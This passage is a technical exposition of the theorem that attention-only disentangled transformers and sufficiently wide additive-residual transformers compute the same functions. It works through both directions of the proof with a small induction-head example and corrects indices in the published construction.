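# Expressive equivalence between disentangled transformers and standard additive-residual transformers

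## The two architectures and what equivalence between them means

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and computes a vector for each position in the sequence. A language model turns the vector at the last position into a prediction of the next token. The network's layers successively update a vector at each position, called the residual stream. In a standard or *additive* transformer, every layer adds its result to this vector, so the vector's width (its number of coordinates) stays the same. In a *disentangled* transformer, every layer appends its result instead, so the earlier contents stay unchanged and the vector gets longer with each layer.

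Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, proved that attention-only disentangled and additive-residual transformers compute the same functions, provided that the additive model can be as wide as needed. Theorists rely on this result because disentangled transformers are easier to analyse. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), for instance, cites it as the reason disentangled transformers are "a faithful object of theoretical study".

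### Tokens, one-hot vectors and attention

The vocabulary has S tokens, and a sequence is written s_1, …, s_T. The one-hot vector of a token s, onehot(s), has S entries, all 0 except for a 1 in place s. Positions also have one-hot vectors, of length T. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector gives one column of the matrix, so a table lookup can be written as a matrix product.

Write the residual stream at some layer as a matrix h with T rows, where row h_i is the vector at position i. A causal attention head carries information between rows, from earlier positions to later ones. It starts from a square matrix A and computes a score h_i A h_jᵀ for every pair of positions. It then sets the scores with j > i to −∞, so that no position draws on what comes after it. The softmax function turns each row of scores into weights: it exponentiates every score and divides by the sum of the row's exponentials.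 Scores of 0, 0 and ln 2 at the third position, say, become weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The T by T matrix of these weights is the head's attention pattern, and each of its rows sums to 1. Multiplying the pattern by h gives every position a weighted average of the rows up to and including its own:

attn(h; A) = softmax(mask(h A hᵀ)) h

In a standard head, A is the product QKᵀ of a query matrix and a key matrix, and a third matrix, the value matrix V, transforms the average before it enters the stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out two features on which the equivalence depends. First, the query and key matrices act only through their product, so a single matrix can replace both without changing the output (though running a model that way would be, in their words, "horribly inefficient"). Second, the attention pattern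 multiplies h from the left, mixing positions, while V multiplies from the right, mixing coordinates within a position, so a head can average and transform in either order with the same result.

### The additive transformer

The additive transformer, in the form that Nichani and colleagues fix for their theorem, has L layers with m_ℓ heads in layer ℓ. It starts from learned embeddings, a d by S matrix E for tokens and a d by T matrix P for positions, and its stream has width d throughout:

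h^(0)_t = E onehot(s_t) + P onehot(t)

h^(ℓ) = h^(ℓ−1) + Σ_i attn(h^(ℓ−1); Q_i K_iᵀ) V_iᵀ, summed over the m_ℓ heads of layer ℓ

output = h^(L) W_Oᵀ

Every head in every layer has its own Q, K and V, and the output matrix W_O turns the final stream into a vector of scores at each position. The definition leaves out layer normalization, bias terms, and the feed-forward networks (MLPs) that alternate with attention in most working models.

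The matrices Q, K and V are all d by d here. Heads in working models usually operate on far fewer dimensions, often 64 or 128 according to Elhage et al. The definition still covers these narrower heads, because each can be written as a square head whose matrices have low rank.

The original description of the transformer also uses the word "concatenate", which can cause confusion, but there it refers to a step inside each layer. The layer concatenates the outputs of its heads, multiplies the result by one output matrix and adds the product to the stream. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one piece per head and show that the procedure is equivalent to each head adding its own contribution to the stream. The stream keeps its width, so the model is an additive transformer.

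### Why anyone appends

Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is 0 before a layer with two heads and 3 after it. The heads may have contributed 1 and 2, or 5 and −2. The stream keeps only the total, so neither a later layer nor a researcher can recover the two contributions from it.

Heads can avoid such collisions by writing to disjoint subspaces of the stream, in which case, as Elhage and colleagues describe it, they do not interact. However, the architecture does not enforce this separation, and the components that write to the stream together have far more dimensions than the stream does. The stream's coordinates also have no fixed meaning, since rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. So even where the heads of a trained model do keep their outputs apart, one still has to find out which directions belong to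 which head. Nichani and colleagues say they append outputs because it is hard to know which subspace contains what and because overlapping outputs create a memory bottleneck.

A calculation in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) illustrates how much a small additive stream can hold. It follows two heads in successive layers, each of which attends to a single other position. After both heads, the stream at one position is the sum of four token embeddings and four position embeddings. The heads' matrices have rotated each of these eight terms into its own subspace, where a third head could read it. In a disentangled transformer, the same eight terms occupy eight separate blocks of coordinates, whatever the weights are.

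### From Transformer Programs to the disentangled transformer

Appending came out of *Learning Transformer Programs*, in which Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) set out to train a transformer by gradient descent and then convert it automatically into a Python program that a person could read and debug. This required a stream made up of named variables, each with its own coordinates. They borrowed the idea of dedicated subspaces from Tracr, a compiler that turns human-written programs into transformer weights, and implemented it by concatenating each module's output to its input. They note in parentheses that this amounts to padding with zeros and then adding, which already gives the easier half of the later theorem.

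Transformer Programs also obey other constraints. In the basic version, every variable is categorical, with k possible values in one-hot form. Each attention head reads exactly one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. The head's matching rule is a k by k table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row, so each query value matches exactly one key value. The head uses hard attention, so it selects only the nearest matching position, or the first token in the sequence if there is no match, and copies the value variable from there. The copy is again a categorical variable with k values, which makes the conversion to Python possible.

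Nichani and colleagues kept the appending and dropped these constraints. A paper on the training of small transformers, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, divides the credit in the same way: Friedman and colleagues proposed the framework, Nichani and colleagues formalized it. Their disentangled transformer has no learned embeddings. It starts from the bare one-hot vectors, side by side, and every head appends its output:

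h^(0)_t = [onehot(s_t), onehot(t)]

h^(ℓ) = [h^(ℓ−1), attn(h^(ℓ−1); Ã_1), …, attn(h^(ℓ−1); Ã_m)], with m = m_ℓ heads in layer ℓ

output = h^(L) W̃_Oᵀ

The stream begins with width d_0 = S + T. Each head appends an average of the entire stream from before the layer, so layer ℓ multiplies the width by 1 + m_ℓ. A single score matrix Ã replaces the product QKᵀ, and its size grows with the stream. There are no value matrices. Nichani and colleagues say that the output matrix W̃_O absorbs them, which is a complete explanation for a one-layer model. In a deeper model, the score matrices of later layers must also absorb the value matrices of earlier layers, as they do in the proof's construction.

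A small case shows how the parts work together. Let the vocabulary be a, b, c and the sequence c a b a, so that S = 3, T = 4 and the stream starts with seven coordinates. Position 3 holds the token b, and its vector is (0,1,0, 0,0,1,0). Give the model two layers with one head each. In the first, let Ã have large entries only where it compares position i with position i−1, so that nearly all of the attention weight of each position falls on its predecessor. (The first position can only draw on itself.) After this layer the vector at position 3 is, up to a tiny error,

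(0,1,0, 0,0,1,0, 1,0,0, 0,1,0,0)

and one can read it off directly: the token here is b, this is position 3, the token before was a, and that was position 2. In the second layer, let Ã give a high score to a pair of positions when the token at the one equals the *preceding* token stored at the other. The last position holds a. The stored predecessors at positions 1 to 4 are c, c, a and b, so only position 3 matches, and the head appends a copy of that position's fourteen coordinates. If W̃_O picks out the first three coordinates of the copy, the model outputs the one-hot vector of b, the token that followed a the last time a appeared.

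Researchers call this two-step mechanism an induction head. It is a special case of the construction that Nichani and colleagues give for sequences in which each token depends on one earlier token. They trained two-layer disentangled transformers on such sequences, with 10 distinct tokens and length 20, and found the mechanism in the weights. In each of the three matrices, nearly all entries outside one block stayed small. The block in the first score matrix converged to the graph of which position depends on which, and the other two blocks converged to identity matrices. An additive transformer would spread the same computation over learned directions, so a plot of its raw weights would not show this block structure.

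### Why the theorem does not cover Transformer Programs

The equivalence holds for Nichani's models but not for Friedman's, although both are called "disentangled". A categorical head in one of Friedman's Transformer Programs always outputs a one-hot vector, so it cannot write a proportion to the stream, such as "a third of the tokens so far are a". A softmax head can write this kind of average, and does so when Ã = 0. However, a softmax head cannot reproduce hard attention exactly, because it gives every visible position some positive weight and only approaches a single choice as its scores grow.

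Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their modules may be less expressive than those of standard transformers, and they cite earlier results on hard attention. Hard attention is not weaker than soft attention in every setting, however. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) gives the usual reason for thinking it weaker, which is that a head that selects one position cannot count, while a head that spreads its weight over several can. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) finds that the comparison depends on how the head breaks ties. For finite-precision models without positional encodings, hard attention that takes the leftmost match is exactly as expressive as soft attention, and hard attention that takes the rightmost match is more expressive. Transformer Programs are a restricted class because they combine hard attention with one-variable reads and one-to-one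 matching rules. Friedman and colleagues loosened the restriction with extra modules, including a head that counts by summing and an MLP that works as a lookup table, but an attention-only theorem does not cover those modules either.

The restrictions have drawbacks, though how large they are is uncertain. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, wrote reference programs by hand and found that composing the permitted operations can take many layers or large lookup tables, but they do not claim that their constructions are the smallest possible. In Friedman and colleagues' experiments, standard transformers did better on most of the algorithmic tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. That gap is weak evidence about expressive power, because for many of the tasks a perfect program exists and training failed to find it.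 Friedman and colleagues therefore mainly blame optimization.

### What the theorem asserts

The vocabulary size S and sequence length T are fixed. An additive transformer with weights θ computes the function f_θ, and a disentangled transformer with weights φ computes the function g_φ. Theorem 3 of Nichani and colleagues has two parts.

For every width d and every additive transformer f_θ of that width, there is a disentangled transformer g_φ with the same number of layers and the same number of heads such that f_θ(s) = g_φ(s) for every sequence s of length T. In symbols:

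∀d ∀θ ∃φ ∀s: f_θ(s) = g_φ(s)

Conversely, for every disentangled transformer g_φ there is an additive transformer f_θ with the same number of layers and heads, and with width d_L, the final width of the disentangled stream, that gives the same output on every sequence:

∀φ ∃θ of width d_L ∀s: f_θ(s) = g_φ(s)

*Expressive equivalence* means that for every model of one kind, some model of the other kind gives the same output on every input. The equality is exact and holds for the whole output vector at every position. Since "∃φ" comes before "∀s", the same weights must work for all S^T sequences. If the order were reversed, the weights could differ for each input, and the statement would be nearly trivial.

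The theorem treats the additive model's width d differently in its two halves. The first half covers additive models of any width. In the second, the disentangled model is given first, and the additive model then has a width that depends on that model. The theorem therefore does not claim that additive transformers of a fixed width d match disentangled ones. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) includes the width condition in its informal version, which likens the disentangled stream to a very wide additive one in which all activations are almost orthogonal.

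For a fixed number of layers and heads, let F_d be the set of functions that additive transformers of width d can compute, and let D be the set that disentangled transformers can compute. The first half of the theorem is that F_d is a subset of D for every d, and the second half is that D is a subset of F_d when d = d_L. So D equals F_d at that width, and widening an additive transformer beyond d_L adds no new functions.

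At small widths, the two architectures compute different sets of functions. One example is the task of outputting, at each position, the one-hot vector of the token at that position. A disentangled transformer can do this with any score matrices, because W̃_O only has to select the first S coordinates of the stream. Every output of an additive transformer is W_O times a vector with d coordinates, so its outputs lie in a space of at most d dimensions, while the S one-hot vectors span S dimensions. An additive transformer of width 5 therefore cannot do the task with 10 tokens, whatever its embeddings, heads and output matrix.

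If no disentangled transformer with two layers and one head per layer can perform a task, then no additive transformer of that shape can either, whatever its width. If a disentangled transformer of that shape can perform the task, the theorem guarantees that an additive transformer of width d_L can too, but it does not cover narrower ones.

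## Simulating a concatenating transformer with an additive one

According to the second half of the theorem, every disentangled transformer has an additive counterpart of width d_L, the final width of the disentangled stream. The proof shows how to construct the counterpart's weights. The additive stream has all d_L coordinates from the start, but the embeddings fill only the first S + T and the rest are zero. Each head then adds its output to coordinates that are still zero, so after each layer the additive stream contains the same values as the disentangled stream, followed by zeros.

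The remark about zero-padding that Friedman and colleagues make in parentheses is the core of this argument. For a layer with input x and head output y, it amounts to the identity

[x, y] = [x, 0] + [0, y]

But the remark concerns one layer at a time, and an additive transformer cannot lengthen its stream between layers. The embedding must therefore include the zeros after x, and every earlier layer must leave them at zero. The zeros before y must come from the value matrix, which has to put the head's output in the coordinates after x. The attention scores must also stay the same in the longer stream.

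Researchers who write transformer weights by hand use the same layout. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), from which Friedman and colleagues took the idea of dedicated subspaces, compiles a program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled model's residual stream has 14 coordinates: 12 for the input embeddings, one for whether the current token is an x, and one for the fraction. The last two are zero until a feed-forward layer fills the first of them and an attention head averages its values over the tokens so far to fill the second. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) describes a hand-built model in which four attention heads fill four dimensions that are empty in the input, so the residual addition "fills in the blanks".

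In both cases, a person, or a compiler working from a person's program, decided which variables needed space. The theorem must hold for every disentangled transformer, whatever its heads compute, so its construction reserves space for the full output of every head.

### The example model

The earlier example, c a b a with S = 3 and T = 4, can serve as a test case. The disentangled model to simulate is Construction 1 of Nichani and colleagues, which includes the induction head as a special case. A token's parent is the earlier position it depends on. In their task, the last token is drawn uniformly at random, so the last position has no parent.

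The matrices have the block structure that Nichani and colleagues also found after training, with exact zeros outside one block in each. If the parent of every position before the last is the one just before it, the matrices for c a b a are:

- **Ã^(1)** (7 by 7): a large number β₁ in row 5, column 4 (position 2 looks at position 1) and in row 6, column 5 (position 3 looks at position 2).
- **Ã^(2)** (14 by 14): a large number β₂ on the diagonal of the block formed by rows 1–3 and columns 8–10.
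- **W̃_O** (3 by 28): the identity in columns 15–17.

Positions 1 to 3 store the tokens c, c and a, as before. Position 4 has no parent in this version, so its scores are all zero and it stores the average of all four positions instead of its predecessor b. The output is the same either way.

In the second layer, the scores of position 4 for positions 1 to 4 are 0, 0, β₂ and β₂/2. The last score is not zero because half of the tokens that position 4 averaged are a's. As β₂ grows, all the weight moves to position 3, and the head appends a copy of that position's 14 coordinates. The final vector at position 4 then has four blocks of seven coordinates:

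| Coordinates | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | (1,0,0, 0,0,0,1) | token a, position 4 |
| 8–14 | (½,¼,¼, ¼,¼,¼,¼) | average over all four positions |
| 15–21 | (0,1,0, 0,0,1,0) | token b, position 3 |
| 22–28 | (1,0,0, 0,1,0,0) | token a, position 2 |

W̃_O reads coordinates 15–17, the token half of the third block, and returns (0,1,0), the one-hot vector of b.

The fourth block contains the input vector of position 2, which position 3 had stored. Nichani and colleagues instead print the last position's own input vector, which has the correct token but the wrong position. Position 3 can match only if its parent holds the same token as position 4, so both vectors contain the token a, but the position should be 2, not 4. The error does not affect the output, because W̃_O ignores this block.

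When several positions match, the head averages them. On c a b a c a, the model would return half b and half c, the frequency with which each followed an a. Construction 1 should compute this frequency in general, but only approximately. One reason is that β₁ and β₂ are finite in any actual model. With both set to 20, the second head puts about 0.99995 of its weight on position 3 and nearly all of the rest on position 4. Another reason is that the first position stores its own token, so it can produce a false match. On a b c a, positions 1 and 2 would both match, and the output would be half a and half b, although only b has followed an a. In a long sequence with many matches, one false match has little effect.

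### The additive model's weights

Write h̃ for the disentangled stream and h for the additive one. Set the width of the additive model to d = d_L, and keep the number of layers and heads. The weights are:

- **E** (d_L by S): the identity I_S in rows 1 to S, zeros below.
- **P** (d_L by T): S rows of zeros, then the identity I_T, then d_L − S − T rows of zeros.
- **Q_i^(ℓ)** (d_L by d_L): the score matrix Ã_i^(ℓ) in the upper left corner, in rows and columns 1 to d_(ℓ−1), zeros elsewhere.
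- **K_i^(ℓ)** (d_L by d_L): the identity of size d_(ℓ−1) in the same corner, zeros elsewhere.
- **V_i^(ℓ)** (d_L by d_L): the identity of size d_(ℓ−1) in rows i·d_(ℓ−1) + 1 to (i+1)·d_(ℓ−1) and columns 1 to d_(ℓ−1), zeros elsewhere.
- **W_O** = W̃_O.

The value matrices append each head's output to the stream. V_i^(ℓ) takes the first d_(ℓ−1) coordinates of the vector that head i has gathered and shifts them by i·d_(ℓ−1) positions. Head 1 therefore writes directly after the part of the stream already in use, head 2 writes directly after head 1, and so on, without gaps or overlap. The last head finishes at coordinate (m_ℓ + 1)·d_(ℓ−1), which equals d_ℓ.

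For the example, the additive stream has width 28. The embeddings put the token in coordinates 1–3 and the position in 4–7. V^(1) has a 7 by 7 identity in rows 8–14, and V^(2) has a 14 by 14 identity in rows 15–28. At position 4, the stream develops as follows (for very large β₁ and β₂):

| | 1–7 | 8–14 | 15–21 | 22–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1,0,0, 0,0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | (1,0,0, 0,0,0,1) | (½,¼,¼, ¼,¼,¼,¼) | 0 | 0 |
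| After layer 2 | (1,0,0, 0,0,0,1) | (½,¼,¼, ¼,¼,¼,¼) | (0,1,0, 0,0,1,0) | (1,0,0, 0,1,0,0) |

Layers with several heads work the same way. Nichani and colleagues also give a construction for tokens that depend on k earlier tokens, in which each of the k first-layer heads fetches a different parent. With k = 2 and the same seven input coordinates, both heads would read coordinates 1–7. The first would write to 8–14 and the second to 15–21.

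### Proof that the outputs agree

The claim is that after every layer ℓ, from 0 to L,

h^(ℓ) = [h̃^(ℓ), 0]

where the zero block has d_L − d_ℓ columns. The proof is by induction on ℓ.

For ℓ = 0, the embedding at position t is E onehot(s_t) + P onehot(t). By the choice of E and P, this sum is the concatenation of onehot(s_t), onehot(t) and zeros, which is h̃^(0)_t padded with zeros.

Now assume the claim for layer ℓ−1. Start with the attention scores of head i. Since K_i is an identity on the first d_(ℓ−1) coordinates, the product Q_i K_iᵀ is just Q_i, which has Ã_i in its corner and zeros elsewhere. So

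h^(ℓ−1) Q_i K_iᵀ (h^(ℓ−1))ᵀ = h̃^(ℓ−1) Ã_i (h̃^(ℓ−1))ᵀ

This is a T by T matrix in both models, whatever the width of the stream. The mask and the softmax therefore act on identical numbers and produce the same attention pattern.

Multiplying the stream by this pattern averages its rows. An average of rows that all end in zeros also ends in zeros, so the head gathers [attn(h̃^(ℓ−1); Ã_i), 0]. The value matrix then moves the first part to coordinates i·d_(ℓ−1) + 1 to (i+1)·d_(ℓ−1), with zeros everywhere else. Summing over the heads of the layer gives

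[0, attn(h̃^(ℓ−1); Ã_1), …, attn(h̃^(ℓ−1); Ã_m), 0]

with d_(ℓ−1) columns of zeros on the left. The previous stream h^(ℓ−1) is non-zero only in those columns. Adding the two gives

[h̃^(ℓ−1), attn(h̃^(ℓ−1); Ã_1), …, attn(h̃^(ℓ−1); Ã_m), 0] = [h̃^(ℓ), 0]

which is the claim for layer ℓ.

At ℓ = L no zeros remain, so h^(L) = h̃^(L). The two models have the same output matrix and therefore the same output at every position, for every input sequence. ∎

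The proof uses no limits or approximations. When β₁ and β₂ are both 20, the additive model puts 0.99995 on position 3, just as the disentangled model does. The small errors come from Construction 1, and the simulation reproduces them.

The induction also depends on later layers leaving the earlier blocks unchanged. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in a subspace of the stream unless another layer deletes it, and they see hints that some heads and neurons in trained models delete information, perhaps to free space. In this construction, no head writes to a coordinate that another head has used, so no information is lost and no coordinate is freed for reuse.

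### Corrections to the published matrices

Nichani and colleagues call this direction of the theorem "clear" and give the matrices without working through the induction. A few indices in the printed version are wrong, which matters to anyone implementing the construction.

The identity in the paper's K_i^(ℓ) has size d_ℓ but should have size d_(ℓ−1). This doesn't change the product Q Kᵀ, because the extra 1s in K are multiplied only by zero columns of Q.

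The same substitution in V_i^(ℓ) does matter. As printed, the matrix copies d_ℓ coordinates and moves them i·d_ℓ places along. In the first layer of the example, it would write to coordinates 15–28, but the second head reads the stored token from coordinates 8–10, which would contain zeros. In the last layer, the printed matrix cannot exist, because its identity block would have to start below row d_L in a matrix with only d_L rows, and the zero block underneath would have negative height. With d_(ℓ−1) in place of d_ℓ throughout, the matrix has the right shape and the induction works.

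The lower block of zeros in P has d_L − d rows. The theorem uses d for the width of the additive model, which is d_L here, so P would have no lower zeros and too few rows. The formula is correct if d means S + T, as it does in the paper's construction for multiple parents. The theorem still holds despite these slips.

### Why the choice of coordinates does not matter

Separate coordinates for each head make the matrices easy to write down, but the simulation does not need them. Take any invertible d_L by d_L matrix R and replace the stream h by hR at every layer. The output stays the same if the weights change to

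E′ = RᵀE, P′ = RᵀP

Q′ = R⁻¹Q, K′ = R⁻¹K

V′ = RᵀV(Rᵀ)⁻¹

W_O′ = W_O(Rᵀ)⁻¹

The attention scores are unchanged because each R cancels with its inverse, giving (hR)(R⁻¹QKᵀ(Rᵀ)⁻¹)(hR)ᵀ = hQKᵀhᵀ. By the same cancellation, the head's contribution to the stream changes from attn(h; QKᵀ)Vᵀ to attn(h; QKᵀ)VᵀR, so it is in the new basis. The output matrix then undoes R.

When R is orthogonal, R⁻¹ equals Rᵀ and the change of basis is a rotation (or a reflection) of the stream. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, gives the rule that a matrix that reads from the stream undoes the rotation on its input side, and a matrix that writes to the stream applies it on its output side. The queries, keys and values inside each head do not change. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimization methods for large models, gives an equivalent rule. Both papers deal with models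 that normalize the stream, which limits the possible changes of basis, but the attention-only model of the theorem has no such limit.

R must be the same at every layer because the stream from before a layer passes unchanged into the sum, so the heads' outputs must be in the same basis as the stream. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) shows that each layer can have its own rotation only if an extra matrix is inserted into every skip connection, the path that carries the old stream past a layer. Within each head, replacing Q by QM and K by K(Mᵀ)⁻¹, for any invertible M, leaves the product QKᵀ unchanged. Putting Ã in the query matrix and an identity in the key matrix is therefore the simplest of infinitely many ways to split the score matrix.

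The simulation works for any invertible R, even one that, unlike a rotation, does not keep the blocks at right angles to one another. The reserved subspaces must be linearly independent, meaning that no non-zero vector in one of them is a sum of vectors from the others. For example, suppose that the stream has two coordinates, and that one head writes a number p along the direction (1,0) and another writes a number q along (1,1). The stream then holds (p + q, q). The directions are not perpendicular, but a later head can read q from the second coordinate and subtract it from the first to get p. If the second head wrote along (2,0) instead, the stream would hold (p + 2q, 0), and no later head could recover p and q.

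In general, let M be the matrix whose rows are the directions into which the additive model writes the d_L coordinates of the concatenated stream, so that h = h̃M. If the rows are linearly independent, there is a matrix N with MN = I, and a later head can recover the concatenated stream as hN. If they are dependent, there is a non-zero vector c with cM = 0, and the concatenated vectors x and x + c produce the same additive vector. Linear independence is therefore necessary and sufficient for every block to be recoverable whatever it contains. Narrower simulations are sometimes possible because a given model may never produce both x and x + c, or its output may not depend on the difference.

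This also makes precise the comparison in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* between a disentangled stream and a very wide stream whose activations are almost orthogonal. The paper's model has two layers with one head each, so its stream doubles in width twice, as the example's does from 7 to 14 to 28. Almost orthogonal directions can be enough for an exact simulation, because n unit vectors are linearly independent if their pairwise inner products are all smaller than 1/(n−1) in absolute value, and a later head can then separate them without error. For 28 directions the bound is 1/27, or about 0.037. A head that instead took inner products with each direction, as if they were perpendicular, would pick up a little of the other blocks.

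Directions can overlap much more than this and still be independent. In one experiment, Nichani and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer, with an MLP between its attention layers, on fixed, randomly drawn embeddings. The stream had width 30 and held 10 token vectors and 20 position vectors. Two such vectors typically have an inner product of around 0.18 in absolute value, but 30 random vectors in 30 dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1. The input was therefore fully recoverable, although no coordinate stood for any particular token or position. The first layer's average attention pattern came close to the graph of which position depends on which, as in the disentangled models. This is evidence only about the first layer, and the stream was much narrower than the 120 coordinates the construction would use for a two-layer, one-head model of this size.

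The choice of basis does not affect which functions the weights can compute, but training may still favor some bases over others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that individual coordinates have special significance in trained transformers, although the theory suggests they should not. They tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimizer, which normalizes its updates separately for each dimension.

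### Whether ordinary heads are large enough

In the narrower heads of working models, QKᵀ and V each have rank at most d_head, the head size. As van Nierop notes, designers often set d_head = d/m, the width of the stream divided by the number of heads in a layer, although the architecture does not require it. The construction may therefore work only because the theorem allows larger heads.

It does not. A head in layer ℓ copies d_(ℓ−1) coordinates, so its value matrix has rank d_(ℓ−1), and the rank of its score matrix is at most the same. A head size of d_(ℓ−1) is therefore enough. The most demanding layer is the last, where heads need d_(L−1) dimensions. If every layer has m heads, then d_L = (1 + m)·d_(L−1), and the usual rule gives

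d_L/m = d_(L−1) + d_(L−1)/m

which is more than d_(L−1). If d_L/m is not a whole number, one can round it down and still have at least d_(L−1).

The c a b a example has one head per layer, so the rule allows 28 dimensions per head, and the second head needs 14. With two heads in each layer, the widths would be 7, 21 and 63. The rule would allow 31 dimensions per head after rounding down, and each head in the second layer would need 21.

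The smaller heads keep only the first d_(ℓ−1) columns of Q and K, since all the others are zero, and add columns of zeros up to the chosen head size. The value matrix splits into a map that reads the first d_(ℓ−1) coordinates and a map that writes them to their new place. Many definitions of attention, including the one Lindner and colleagues use, also divide the scores by the square root of the head size. Multiplying Q by the same number cancels this division.

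The rule can fail when layers have different numbers of heads but share one head size. For example, with seven input coordinates, eight heads in the first layer and one in the second, the widths are 7, 63 and 126. Dividing 126 by eight and rounding down gives a head size of 15, but the second layer's head has to copy 63 coordinates. If each layer instead divides d_L by its own number of heads, every head is large enough, because d_L is at least (1 + m_ℓ)·d_(ℓ−1) for every layer ℓ.

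## Simulating an additive transformer with a concatenating one

The other half of the theorem converts an additive transformer of any width d into a disentangled one with the same number of layers and heads. The disentangled model has no embeddings or value matrices, so the construction stores plain averages and applies the missing matrices only when a later head or the output matrix uses the result.

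### Applying the value matrix later

Suppose a head puts weight 1/4 on a position that holds the vector x and weight 3/4 on a position that holds y. An additive head averages the two and multiplies by its value matrix V:

V(¼x + ¾y) = ¼Vx + ¾Vy

Once the attention weights are fixed, attention is linear, so V can be applied after the head instead of inside it. If the head stores ¼x + ¾y, any later component that uses the transformed vector can multiply by V itself. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on storing language models at lower numerical precision, uses the same property when it rotates a head's value vectors and undoes the rotation in the head's output matrix. The output stays the same because rotating the value vectors rotates their weighted sum in the same way.

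The embedding matrix E can also be applied later. In the c a b a example, position 4 stored the token proportions (½, ¼, ¼). Multiplying them by E gives half the embedding of a plus a quarter each of the embeddings of b and c, the same vector a head would get by averaging the embeddings directly.

The attention weights, however, are not fixed in advance. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which one runs a model once to record its attention patterns, then again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the outputs are a linear function of the tokens, so one could move the value matrices freely. But in the first run, each layer after the first computes its pattern from vectors that earlier value matrices have transformed. A disentangled model has to compute the same scores from untransformed averages, so its later score matrices must contain the earlier value matrices.

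Short descriptions of the architecture, such as those in *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) and *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), leave this out and mention only the output matrix.

### The read-out matrices

The proof keeps track of the postponed matrices with one *read-out matrix* Z^(ℓ) per layer, which turns the concatenated stream into the additive stream at that layer. It starts with the embeddings side by side, and each layer extends it by one block per head:

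Z^(0) = [E, P]

Z^(ℓ) = [Z^(ℓ−1), V_1^(ℓ) Z^(ℓ−1), …, V_m^(ℓ) Z^(ℓ−1)], for ℓ = 1, …, L, with m = m_ℓ

Z^(ℓ) has d rows and d_ℓ columns, one column for each coordinate of the disentangled stream. The column gives the direction in the additive stream to which that coordinate contributes. The weights of the disentangled model are then

Ã_i^(ℓ) = (Z^(ℓ−1))ᵀ Q_i^(ℓ) (K_i^(ℓ))ᵀ Z^(ℓ−1)

W̃_O = W_O Z^(L)

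The printed proof by Nichani and colleagues differs from these formulas in two places. It defines Ã with V where K should be, although its induction and worked one-layer case both use K. It also states the recursion for ℓ > 1, but the recursion has to start at ℓ = 1, because otherwise Z^(1) is undefined and even a one-layer model has no output matrix.

For a model with two layers and one head in each, write V for the first layer's value matrix, Z for Z^(0), and B for the second layer's product QKᵀ. Since Z^(1) = [Z, VZ], the second score matrix has four blocks:

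| | Key: original input | Key: what the first head stored |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: original input** | ZᵀBZ | ZᵀBVZ |
| **Query: what the first head stored** | ZᵀVᵀBZ | ZᵀVᵀBVZ |

Three of the four blocks contain V. Elhage and colleagues call the upper right block K-composition, in which an earlier head's output affects the keys of a later one, and the lower left block Q-composition, in which it affects the queries. The induction head in the c a b a example needs only the upper right block, because it compares the current token with the stored predecessor of every other position. An additive model translates into exactly that head only if EᵀBVE equals β₂ times the identity.

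*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) gives the same translation one block at a time. It rewrites a transformer as a program whose variables hold token and position information, with a separate variable for each path through the attention heads. The interaction between two variables in a head's scores is the product of the value matrices along the query's path, the head's query and key matrices, and the value matrices along the key's path. This formula has K on the key side, which independently supports the correction above. The paper also recovers the additive stream at every layer as a sum over variables, each multiplied by its own matrix. Leaving out the MLPs that the paper's models also contain, these matrices placed side by side form Z^(ℓ).

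### The induction, line by line

With h for the additive stream and h̃ for the disentangled one, as before, the claim is that for every layer ℓ from 0 to L,

h^(ℓ) = h̃^(ℓ) (Z^(ℓ))ᵀ

For ℓ = 0, the additive stream at position t is E onehot(s_t) + P onehot(t). This is [E, P] times the concatenation of the two one-hot vectors, so the claim holds.

Now assume the claim for layer ℓ−1. To keep the lines short, write h, h̃ and Z for the streams and the read-out matrix at layer ℓ−1, and drop the layer index from Q, K and V. By the definition of the additive transformer,

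h^(ℓ) = h + Σ_i attn(h; Q_i K_iᵀ) V_iᵀ

The induction hypothesis lets us replace h with h̃Zᵀ:

h^(ℓ) = h̃Zᵀ + Σ_i attn(h̃Zᵀ; Q_i K_iᵀ) V_iᵀ

The next step moves Z out of the attention operation. Writing out the definition of attn gives

attn(h̃Zᵀ; Q_i K_iᵀ) = softmax(mask(h̃ Zᵀ Q_i K_iᵀ Z h̃ᵀ)) h̃ Zᵀ

The four matrices in the middle of the scores multiply to Ã_i, so the softmax receives the same numbers as in the disentangled model. Outside the softmax, the attention pattern multiplies h̃ from the left and Zᵀ multiplies it from the right. By associativity the head can average first, and the right-hand side is attn(h̃; Ã_i) Zᵀ. Substituting this, and using ZᵀV_iᵀ = (V_i Z)ᵀ, gives

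h^(ℓ) = h̃Zᵀ + Σ_i attn(h̃; Ã_i) (V_i Z)ᵀ

The last step is block multiplication. A row of blocks times a column of blocks is the sum of the products of matching blocks, so

h^(ℓ) = [h̃, attn(h̃; Ã_1), …, attn(h̃; Ã_m)] [Z, V_1 Z, …, V_m Z]ᵀ = h̃^(ℓ) (Z^(ℓ))ᵀ

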